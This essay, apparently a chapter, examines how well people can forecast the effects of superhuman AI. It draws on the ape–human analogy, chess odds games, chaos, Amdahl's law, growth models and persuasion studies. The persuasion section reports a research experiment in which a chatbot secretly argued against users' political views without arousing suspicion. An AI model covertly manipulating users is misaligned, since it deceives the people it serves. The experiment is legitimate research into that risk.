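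For forecasting, how far ahead apes can predict matters more than whether they represent beliefs or follow a good rule, since either can produce a correct prediction. The films test predictions a few seconds ahead. Mathias Osvath reported in 2009 that Santino, a chimpanzee at a Swedish zoo, looked further ahead when he collected stones in the morning and threw them at visitors hours later. Nobody has shown that apes forecast anything years ahead, including the behaviour of other apes. Their failure to foresee human history is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a gap in intelligence, because they would have failed at any forecast of that length.

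### Familiar dangers and new means

Wild animals learn which people to fear. For *Lasting recognition of threatening people by wild American crows* (2010), John Marzluff and colleagues wore a mask while trapping and releasing crows near Seattle. Crows later scolded and mobbed people of different ages and sizes who wore that mask, but few scolded the trappers when they wore a different mask or none. The crows still recognised the mask 2.7 years later. In Kenya, Karen McComb and colleagues (2014) played recorded voices to elephant families. The elephants were more likely to bunch together defensively when they heard Maasai men, who sometimes spear elephants, than when they heard Maasai women or Kamba men, who pose less of a threat.

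Animals with no such experience can be helpless. In 1741 the naturalist Georg Steller described giant sea cows in the North Pacific that let people come close enough to touch them. Hunters had wiped them out by about 1768. Charles Darwin found the birds of the Galápagos so tame in 1835 that he pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. William Cooper and colleagues (2014) compared 66 species of lizard and found that island lizards let a person come closer before fleeing than mainland lizards did, and that this distance shrank the farther the island was from the mainland.

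The island lizards are tame because their ancestors lived with few predators and fleeing from harmless animals wastes time and energy, not because they are less intelligent than their mainland relatives. Their tameness is evidence that they lack experience with predators, which some animals gain quickly. Joel Berger and colleagues (2001) found that moose that had lost calves to newly returned wolves became highly sensitive to the sound of howling within a single generation. The sea cows had only 27 years to learn to fear humans before they went extinct and, as far as anyone knows, they never did.

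New hunting methods defeat even experienced animals at first. Suppose an antelope runs whenever a person comes within 60 metres. This protects it from a thrown spear but not from a rifle that can kill at 300 metres, although the hunter's goal is the same. Animals can adapt later. Festus Ihwagi and colleagues (2018) found that elephants in northern Kenya did more of their travelling at night where poaching was worse. In Rwanda in 2012, conservation workers saw two young gorillas dismantle a poacher's snare, days after another snare had killed a young gorilla. Both groups responded to a danger they had already met, and nothing suggests that they could have predicted a rifle or a snare before people used one.

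Farming is harder still to foresee, because it does not begin with anything an animal would recognise as a threat. A gorilla could watch people plant seeds and correctly predict that they would return the next day to plant more. But it cannot observe the population growth, trade and land law that lead to the loss of the forest. So the first premise is true for new methods, which have changed animals' lives the most, but false for much of what people do near animals every day.

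### Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that humans can understand whatever an AI understands. If he is right, the second premise fails. In a reply to Rees, quoted in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he says that if human brains lack only speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If the claim is instead that people could not understand some things even with unlimited aids, Deutsch considers it an appeal to the supernatural, because it amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation.

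David Deutsch bases the first part on the theory of computation in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *David Deutsch*. He argues that a brain can run any program that any other computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that technology that speeds up an AI's thinking could do the same for people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws on the same theory in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He notes that, as far as computer scientists know, no machine can be as far beyond today's computers as those are beyond the simplest automata. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, only faster or slower. Aaronson therefore rejects the idea that future AI must be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs.

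Readers in the forum discussion object that running a program is not the same as understanding it. Someone with an endless notebook could calculate an enormous number step by step without being able to say what the answer meant. One reader observes that a small child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing why anyone does so, and might not notice forgetting how. Another points out that the theory requires unlimited memory, which neither people nor AI systems have. Deutsch's second possibility is also hard to test, because nobody can list the ideas humans cannot have.

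Deutsch tells Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a fully human mind if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons. Apes still do not foresee rifles because they lack that program, so a universal brain alone guarantees little. Unlike apes, humans do have the program on Deutsch's account, but they lack most of the particular knowledge that a more capable AI would have.

Understanding an explanation is also easier than predicting it before anyone has found it. Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that nobody can foresee the content of future knowledge. His answer to Rees in the same book gives reason to hope that people could follow what an AI had done, but much less reason to think that they could have forecast it.

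### Language and mathematics

No other species has writing, mathematics, or a language that can express an unlimited range of ideas. Some people think these abilities mark a final threshold, and that a more capable AI would therefore differ from us only in degree. One reply is that a species below a threshold cannot describe it. Apes could not have said what language would add, and we might be equally unable to describe a comparable step beyond language, if there is one.

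Experiments with chess, where machines are already far ahead of humans, slightly favour the first view. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023), working with DeepMind, searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for strategic ideas that differed from those in human games, and showed examples to four grandmasters. After studying them, all four did better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, whereas no number of examples has taught a chimpanzee chess. But the grandmasters were among the best players in the world, and the researchers chose ideas they had reason to think could be taught.

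Mathematics also lets people reason about things they cannot picture. Students routinely calculate distances in ten-dimensional space, which nobody can visualise. People can also prove limits on what any computer could do without knowing how a particular one works. Apes cannot reason this way, so their failure to foresee human actions is poor evidence that people could say nothing in advance about a more capable system.

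### Understanding that comes too late

Aaronson concedes that if an AI thought ten thousand times as fast as a person, people could follow history only by playing it in "extreme slow motion". Such an AI would do 27 years of human thinking in a day. People could perhaps understand any single day's work, but they would fall further behind every day.

Mathematicians already face a mild version of this. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that AI systems are producing beautiful new ideas and expects that all mathematicians will soon feel unable to keep up. He compares them with undergraduates he knew who could understand the material, but so much more slowly than the best students that they gave up on research. Sahai does not think the ideas are beyond people. He wants many research groups to each spend a term or a year on one set of ideas, with help from AI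 systems.

If AI systems produced 100 such sets of ideas a year and each took one group a year to understand, 100 groups could keep up. If output doubled every year, it would take 3,200 groups to keep up after five years. AI tutors could shorten the work, but Sahai argues that deep understanding requires time and a sustainable pace.

His main example is a proposed one-terawatt fusion power station based on principles no human had thought of. People would not have foreseen the design, but they could still study it before deciding whether to build it. This works only if someone can delay the project. In a war, or in a market where competitors do not wait, people might have to act before they understood the design, and being able to understand it in theory would then be of little use.

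### Building and inspecting AI

Apes did not make humans the way developers make AI systems. The *Taipei Times* (2024) says that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line by pure chance about 10 million years ago. AI developers choose the training data and rewards, test a system before releasing it, and can examine its internal calculations or run it again from the same starting point. Apes could do none of this with humans, so in this respect the comparison understates people's influence over AI.

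Making something does not require understanding it, however. Farmers bred wheat and dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. They could predict the traits they selected for, such as a sheepdog's interest in sheep, much better than side effects such as inherited disease. Similarly, if apes had bred humans by keeping those who shared the most fruit, they would have had good reason to expect humans to share but no reason to expect them to plant orchards and build fences.

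Developers can inspect an AI system and discover a plan before the system acts on it, an advantage the apes in the fable would lack. How much this helps depends on whether people can interpret what they find and whether the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Developers cannot inspect a system that does not exist yet, so the fact that people build AI is a better reason for confidence about the next model than about one ten years away.

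### Whether intelligence is one ladder

The analogy places chimpanzees, humans and AI on a single scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky (2008) draws this scale in *My Childhood Role Model* and argues that the distance between Einstein and the village idiot, which looks large to us, is tiny compared with the distance from either to a chimpanzee. His scale also leaves room for AI far above Einstein. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

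Russell responds to Kelly with the example of chimpanzees in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, but that does not protect chimpanzees from humans. The memory example is shaky, because people who practised the task later did about as well as the best chimpanzee, but Russell's point does not depend on it. An agent can have power over others without being better at everything, provided that it is better at what matters in a conflict.

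That reply supports the claim about power better than the claim about prediction. Russell himself calls a single scale "completely inapplicable" to AI, and the mathematician Terence Tao, in *Math 2.0* (2026), finds AI's abilities uneven even within mathematics. An AI could therefore be as far beyond us at designing proteins as we are beyond chimpanzees, yet be quite easy to predict when running a shop. A forecaster would have to make the comparison separately for each kind of work.

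Brock (2026) similarly objects in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that the comparison with gorillas illustrates helplessness without identifying which AI abilities would make people helpless, or how they would give AI power over people who resist. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), he adds that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. This is too strong for narrow tasks, where ratings and test scores do measure amounts of something. But no measurement places chimpanzees, humans and AI on one scale, so nobody can check whether the gap between chimpanzees and humans equals the gap between humans and AI.

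### People separated by centuries

Comparing people from different periods avoids some of these problems. Someone from the year 1000 had much the same brain as someone alive today, and the two differ mainly in knowledge, tools and institutions. The medieval person could not have foreseen antibiotics, but could learn about them in an afternoon from a teacher with a microscope. In Patel's interview, Deutsch gives the similar example of relatives who had to move to a foreign country and soon spoke languages they had never expected to learn.

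In the 13th century, the English friar Roger Bacon wrote that people could make ships without rowers, carriages that moved without animals, and flying machines. These were things that people had long wanted and could see no reason to rule out. He was right about all three, but he got the means wrong. His flying machine had a person sitting in the middle, turning a device that beat artificial wings like a bird's. He also had no way to say when the inventions would arrive. Aaronson asks whether there is any forecast of the 21st century written before 1950 that doesn't seem mostly quaint now.

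Some writers use spans of history to describe how much AI might change the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a century of progress compressed into a decade. At that speed, the six years and eight months between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima would become eight months. In one scenario in Aaronson's *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, AI changes human life as much as the last 20,000 years did. Nobody farmed 20,000 years ago, so a forecaster of that time would have been almost as badly placed as an ape to predict cities. But unlike an ape's children, the forecaster's children could have become engineers if they had grown up in a modern city.

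People can learn quickly and still lose. In 1532 fewer than 200 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose people had never seen horses or guns. Within about five years, Inca forces were using captured horses and weapons against the Spanish, but they did not regain their empire. The gap in understanding closed much faster than the gap in power, a difference that a comparison with gorillas could not reveal.

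The comparison between centuries also has a weakness. People in every period could assume that their descendants would have human needs and bodies, which is how Bacon knew they would want to fly. An AI might want something no person has wanted. The medieval forecaster is probably the closer parallel for a system that does what its users ask, but even that comparison may be too optimistic for a system with unfamiliar goals.

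### An illustration with little weight as evidence

The history of apes and humans would be the same whether or not people could foresee what a superhuman AI would do, so it should change a forecaster's opinion only to the extent that the forecaster already believes AI will relate to humans as humans relate to apes. That belief needs independent support. The comparison also rests on one case, since only one species has ever developed mathematics and industry. It cannot show how often a gap in ability leaves the less capable species unable to predict the more capable one, or how often it leads to the less capable species' defeat. Great apes do better than monkeys on most tests of reasoning, yet several species of monkey are far more numerous and widespread than any wild ape.

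As an illustration, the comparison is most useful for separating forecasts about a system's aims from forecasts about its means. "The system will try to win the contract" resembles a crow's expectation that the masked person will set a trap, since it extends a known aim and a familiar kind of behaviour. "The system can win only by offering a lower price" assumes that the means will stay the same, as the antelope's 60 metres does. A forecaster who relies on the second kind of forecast should want a reason to think the list of means is complete, such as a law of physics or the rules of a game.

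## From greater ability to effects in the world

Even if a forecaster knew exactly how capable a future AI system would be, its effects would still depend on what resources it had, who opposed it and how quickly everything around it could change. Chess players can measure part of this with odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. The results show how much material its extra skill can replace.

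### Chess with missing pieces

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. titotal's rating is about 1,100 and Stockfish's is about 3,550, so the Elo formula gives titotal one win in about 1.3 million games when both sides start with all their pieces. With Stockfish's queen missing, titotal won nine games out of ten, and with two bishops missing, about half. With only a rook missing, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to get a win.

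titotal concludes that a large enough advantage in resources can beat any advantage in intelligence. On this view, people might defeat a much more intelligent AI if they caught it early, while it still relied on them for electricity and computers.

But Stockfish was a poor test of the limits of skill. It assumes that its opponent will reply as well as possible, so it doesn't look for moves that might tempt a weak player into a mistake. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has since built programs for odds games that are designed to account for human errors. They avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) puts the queen-odds version's rating at 2,000 to 2,700, depending on the time limit. A player of titotal's strength would almost certainly lose to it.

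Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) report later results. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2025), covers Leela's matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Opponent's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
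| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to beat the program in the queen-for-knight challenge, although several other grandmasters and nine international masters tried.

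At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in fast games and 2,321 in slow ones, so more time to think helped its opponents by nearly 600 points. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, Leela is evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 at rook odds and about 2,600 at knight odds. If Leela's rating in an ordinary game is around 3,500, playing without a rook lowers it by about 1,100 points and playing without a knight by about 900. These figures are rough because ratings from games between programs do not match human ratings exactly.

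The program's improvement at odds chess came largely from a better model of its opponent. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) compared two ways of searching for moves at queen odds. With ordinary search, the program won 23 per cent of games against a fixed opponent when it examined 100 positions a move, 35 per cent at 800 and only 25 per cent at 20,000. The deeper it searched, the closer to perfect it assumed its opponent's replies would be. Joshi's method stops updating its estimate of the opponent's replies after a small number of visits to a position, so it continues to allow for mistakes. With this method, the program won 37, 58 and 82 per cent of games at the same three search sizes.

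Someone extrapolating from ordinary search would have concluded that more computing power had stopped helping. The rules and the queen handicap had stayed the same, and the program needed no extra skill at ordinary chess. Kaufman wrote in March 2025 that "we keep blowing by what we thought those limits were", in a message quoted in the comments on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*.

The same commenters doubt that chess can show how much of a material disadvantage skill would overcome in a conflict with AI. A chess program cannot hide, recruit allies or put off the game until it is stronger, and an intelligent agent short of resources would probably try all three. But people could also have a much larger advantage over a newly built AI than an extra queen gives a chess player. Chess supports only the general point that skill can make up for a surprising, but not unlimited, lack of material.

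### Forecasting a chaotic system

Some limits apply to any agent, however intelligent. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every two days, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by two days. Extending a ten-day forecast to 30 days would take ten halvings, or measurements about a thousand times as precise. Extending it to a year would take measurements about 10⁵³ times as precise.

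That is a demanding requirement, but not a strict limit. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) explains that a strict limit arises if small errors grow faster than large ones. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), errors in large weather patterns double in about five days, but errors in thunderstorm-sized patterns double in a few minutes. Suppose the first halving of the initial error extends the forecast by two days, the next adds one day, the next half a day, and so on. The total gain can never exceed four days, even with almost perfect measurements. Published estimates of the limit for weather forecasts range from 7 to 15 days.

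Researchers now dispute the two-week limit on weather forecasting. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study that extrapolated from the five-day doubling time of errors in an early computer model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used the weather that followed to find the initial conditions that would have given the best forecasts from GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. These conditions reduced the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, and in a smaller set of forecasts some skill lasted 33 days.

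Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing how the weather turned out. The adjusted starting conditions also helped a second weather model much less, cutting its error by 21 per cent at best, which suggests that they partly compensated for GraphCast's faults. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) got a similar improvement by adjusting the model instead of the starting conditions. The version of GraphCast they used is also too coarse to represent thunderstorms, where errors grow fastest. A more capable forecaster would still face growing errors, but it might be able to forecast more than two weeks ahead.

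### Searches, experiments and slow steps

Other problems require exponentially more computation as they get larger. Trying every possible 128-bit encryption key at 10¹⁸ keys a second would take about 11 trillion years. An agent with a million times as much computing power would still need 11 million years. The extra power only lets it search keys 20 bits longer in the same time.

Experiments can take a fixed time because the process they study does. A drug project with four rounds, each a two-year trial followed by six months of analysis and planning, would take ten years. If AI made the analysis and planning instant, the project would still take eight years.

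The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the steps that take 90 per cent of a job's time become instant, the whole job is ten times faster. If those steps become only ten times as fast, the job is about 5.3 times faster. If steps taking 99 per cent of the time become instant, the job is 100 times faster, so the overall speedup depends heavily on the few steps that remain slow.

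### Other routes to the same goal

Each of these limits applies to one method of reaching a goal, but forecasts of AI's effects usually concern whether the goal is reached at all. An agent that cannot find an encryption key by search might steal it, or find a flaw in the software that uses it. An agent that cannot predict next year's weather could grow its crops in a greenhouse. One commenter on the chess experiment suggests that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead.

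Exponential growth in computing time often describes the worst case, and many real problems are easier. The number of possible routes through a set of points grows faster than exponentially with the number of points. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points and proved that none was shorter.

A more capable agent might also shorten a series of experiments. If each of the four drug trials decides between two options, a laboratory could test all 16 combinations at once and finish in two years, but it would have to run 16 trials. An agent that understood the biology well enough to rule out most combinations beforehand would need fewer trials. Similarly, a company can sometimes remove the slowest step in a job by reorganising the work.

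Some goals can't be reached by working around limits on prediction or time. A greenhouse can protect crops from unpredictable weather, but it doesn't help someone whose goal is to know the temperature in Paris at noon a year from now. A trial that must show that patients survive for five years takes at least five years, unless regulators accept some earlier sign of success.

Vinge's principle applies here too, since predicting how an agent will get around a limit may require as much ability as the agent has. A calculation of how long the known method would take is sound, but it applies only to that method.

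### The dispute over returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In economics, marginal returns are the extra output from adding a little more of one input, such as labour, while the others stay fixed. Amodei lists factors that could limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos and complexity, human institutions and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to matter most at first, and expects that intelligence will make it possible to get round many of them over time.

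Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries drive much of this progress, and that scientists could often have made them earlier. For example, researchers knew of the bacterial DNA sequences called CRISPR in the 1980s but took about 25 more years to turn them into a tool for editing genes.

With instant thinking, the ten-year drug project would still need eight years of trials, so it would be only 1.25 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, the agent would also have to cut the trials to one year. Amodei's prediction therefore depends mostly on AI finding ways to need fewer or shorter experiments, which is the hardest part to check in advance.

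The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and changes in how people and organisations work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are cautious.

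One reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can help people adopt it. An AI system can redesign a production process, write the training material and answer the staff's questions. It could also help new companies replace those that adapt slowly. But it cannot by itself change a law or make a hospital accept legal responsibility for the AI's mistakes. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the delay comes from work AI could do and how much from decisions people will keep for themselves.

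*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues that there are limits to how far an AI system can improve itself. To predict better, a system can calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions or get better data. Its accuracy can improve only until its calculations are perfect, and its hardware limits its speed. It has no intelligent way to choose better assumptions without data, and it cannot collect data without interacting with the world. If improvements become harder to find as the system becomes more intelligent, its intelligence may grow steadily instead of explosively.

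These ceilings exist, but Benthall does not show that they are close. Perfect calculation is far out of reach for most real problems, so a system could improve a great deal before reaching it. It could also buy hardware or run experiments, as Benthall accepts. The argument rules out unlimited improvement by pure thought, but not very large improvement from better methods, more chips and more data together.

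### Growth models with and without an explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models the same disagreement by treating the economy as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do. The effect of automation on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, the tasks that machines cannot do limit the growth of the whole economy.

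Suppose that AI takes over tasks with 90 per cent of the weight in the economy and their output rises a thousandfold, while the output of the remaining tasks stays the same. Total output is then

Y = (0.9 × 1000^ρ + 0.1)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1 this formula does not apply, and total output rises by a factor of 1000^0.9.

| Elasticity σ | Rise in total output | Highest possible rise, however much the AI tasks grow |
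|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.9 | about 370-fold | a billionfold |
| 1 | about 500-fold | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the calculation is the same as Amdahl's law. At 0.9, the remaining human tasks still set a ceiling in theory, but it is too high to matter. A proof that bottlenecks limit growth is therefore of little use without an estimate of how much they limit it.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest forecasts. He estimated that AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6 per cent of the economy within ten years and save about 14 per cent of their cost on average. Multiplying the two gives a rise in productivity of about 0.7 per cent over the decade. The method is sound for small changes, but it takes the list of affected tasks as given. Acemoglu based that list on the abilities and costs of AI in the early 2020s, so the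 estimate is of little use for predicting the effects of a system that could do most jobs.

At the other end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth in 2023. If AI can replace human workers in general, a richer economy can build more AI workers, who produce more goods and ideas and so make the economy richer still. If growth starts at 3 per cent a year and its rate rises with the square root of output, the first doubling of output takes about 20 years, and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. Output in this model becomes infinite after 67 years. In a real economy, something would stop the acceleration long before then, but the model does not show what or when.

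Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth plausible if AI can replace labour broadly, but think that high confidence is not yet justified. The models differ in one assumption, whether there will still be important tasks that AI and robots cannot do and that have no substitute. If such tasks remain, their slow growth eventually limits growth in the whole economy. Otherwise, growth can keep accelerating until it reaches a physical limit or a shortage of something that AI cannot make.

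### Persuasion in a contest and in ordinary use

Persuasion is one of the few abilities for which researchers have measured both superhuman performance and its effects in ordinary use. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

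The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about another topic, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. After studying and practising against the AI that beat them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The advantage came from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words in a typical reply and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, it beat the experts by giving people more information, and explaining the results does not require a form of persuasion that people could not understand.

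Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. These results cast some doubt on that prediction but do not refute it, because neither agreeing with a policy nor giving to charity is clearly against a person's interests.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features and paid 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

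The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale built from three questions, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations respectively.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of the people assigned to covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics, but the subject still never came up for 40 per cent of that group. If the covert arguments had no effect on those people, the average effect on the others was about 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. Passing remarks are therefore also much less persuasive than a discussion. The comparison somewhat overstates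 the advantage of open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, an effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations after three weeks.

A more persuasive model with the same few openings might double the effect of each remark, which would raise the shift from about 1 point to about 2. A model that was better at creating openings could do more, but the chatbot in the experiment had instructions not to arouse suspicion. The experiment also did not test other routes, such as making people want to discuss politics or persuading a small number of officials or journalists. The result is good evidence against assuming that success in a persuasion contest carries over to everyday use, but weak evidence about a system that can choose its own methods.

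Even a small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. If every voter used a chatbot and it moved 1 per cent of them from one side to the other, the margin would change by 2 points, enough to decide a close election. If only a quarter of voters used it and it moved the same share of them, the margin would change by half a point.

### Productivity while AI solved famous problems

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the same month, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range of annual growth over the previous two years.

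A large gain in AI's ability can have little effect on the economy. Suppose research mathematics makes up 0.01 per cent of the economy (a made-up figure). If AI made all of it free, total output would rise by about 0.01 per cent. A theorem can also take a long time to become useful. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for more than 2,000 years before cryptographers used them to protect messages in the 1970s.

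Larger effects could also be hard to see. If AI made a tenth of all work 20 per cent faster, total output per hour would rise by 1.7 per cent. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.6 percentage points a year, about the size of ordinary changes in productivity growth. The Bureau's figure cannot show what growth would have been without AI, but it does rule out the idea that solving the hardest problems in mathematics is enough to transform the economy within months.

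Early economic effects give little guidance about stronger systems, because people who expect large effects eventually and people who doubt them both expect small effects at first. By Amdahl's law, making half of a job instant only doubles its speed, while going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. An economy could see modest gains for years and then very large ones as the last slow steps disappeared, or the gains could stay modest because those steps remained. Better evidence would be whether the slow steps are getting faster, for example whether drugs are taking fewer years to get from discovery to approval.

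## Reasoning about outcomes that cannot be modelled

Forecasters cannot calculate what would change within five years if an AI system far better than the best human scientists went into use, because nobody has a model of such a system. Governments and companies may still have to make decisions that depend on the answer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that when people cannot avoid a choice, doing nothing is one of their options, and they have to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

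It is easier to see what each method can do with a narrower question, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves about 50 new medicines a year, would approve at least 500 in the fifth year after the system arrived. The obvious argument against this is that a new medicine typically spends about ten years in human trials and review, so nearly everything approved in the fifth year would have been in trials before the system existed.

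### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an argument gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means "the argument is sound", then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a safety study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. The study is 99 per cent likely to be sound, and if it is not, the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The first term is then just under one in a million and the second is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the study's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the study is wrong.

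Lowering the study's own estimate would barely change this total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be nearly that sure that a long physics argument contains no mistake.

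Ord and colleagues estimate the rate of serious mistakes partly from retractions. If every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers in a large biomedical database would probably be retracted, and many flawed papers never are. They also distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model built from it and in the calculations. Lord Kelvin wrongly put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory did not include radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

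Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. One safety analysis for an earlier accelerator took about 30 steps to reach a risk of less than two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole analysis had a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case after the accelerator had run for five years. The case relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody could have lived to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, so correcting a flaw does not always raise the estimate.

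Doubt about an argument can, in general, lower a probability as easily as raise it, as Ord and colleagues accept. But almost any alternative to an estimate close to zero is higher, and almost any alternative to one close to 100 per cent is lower. Allowing for this doubt therefore weakens confident forecasts in either direction, such as that AI will certainly transform medicine or that it certainly will not. It makes little difference to a forecast of 40 per cent unless the argument is quite likely to be wrong.

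A second, independent argument reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. If each argument has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Combining forecasts about AI seldom reduces the risk this much, because many of them extend the same recent trends and would fail together.

For the medicines, suppose the argument from trial times implies a 1 per cent chance of 500 approvals. A forecaster thinks the argument is only 70 per cent likely to hold, because the system might find ways to shorten trials, and gives 500 approvals a 30 per cent chance if the argument fails. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 9.7 per cent. The chance of 500 approvals if the argument fails is the hardest input to justify. Varying it from 0 to 100 per cent gives totals from 0.7 to 30.7 per cent, and the forecaster has to guess where in that range the answer lies.

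### A share of probability for outcomes not on the list

An argument can also fail because nobody thought of the outcome that occurs. Steele and Stefánsson give an example of this limited awareness, or unawareness, in *Beyond Uncertainty*. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, its leaders did not consider that burning imported coal instead would warm the climate. Their decision was arguably right, but they did not know one of the best reasons for it.

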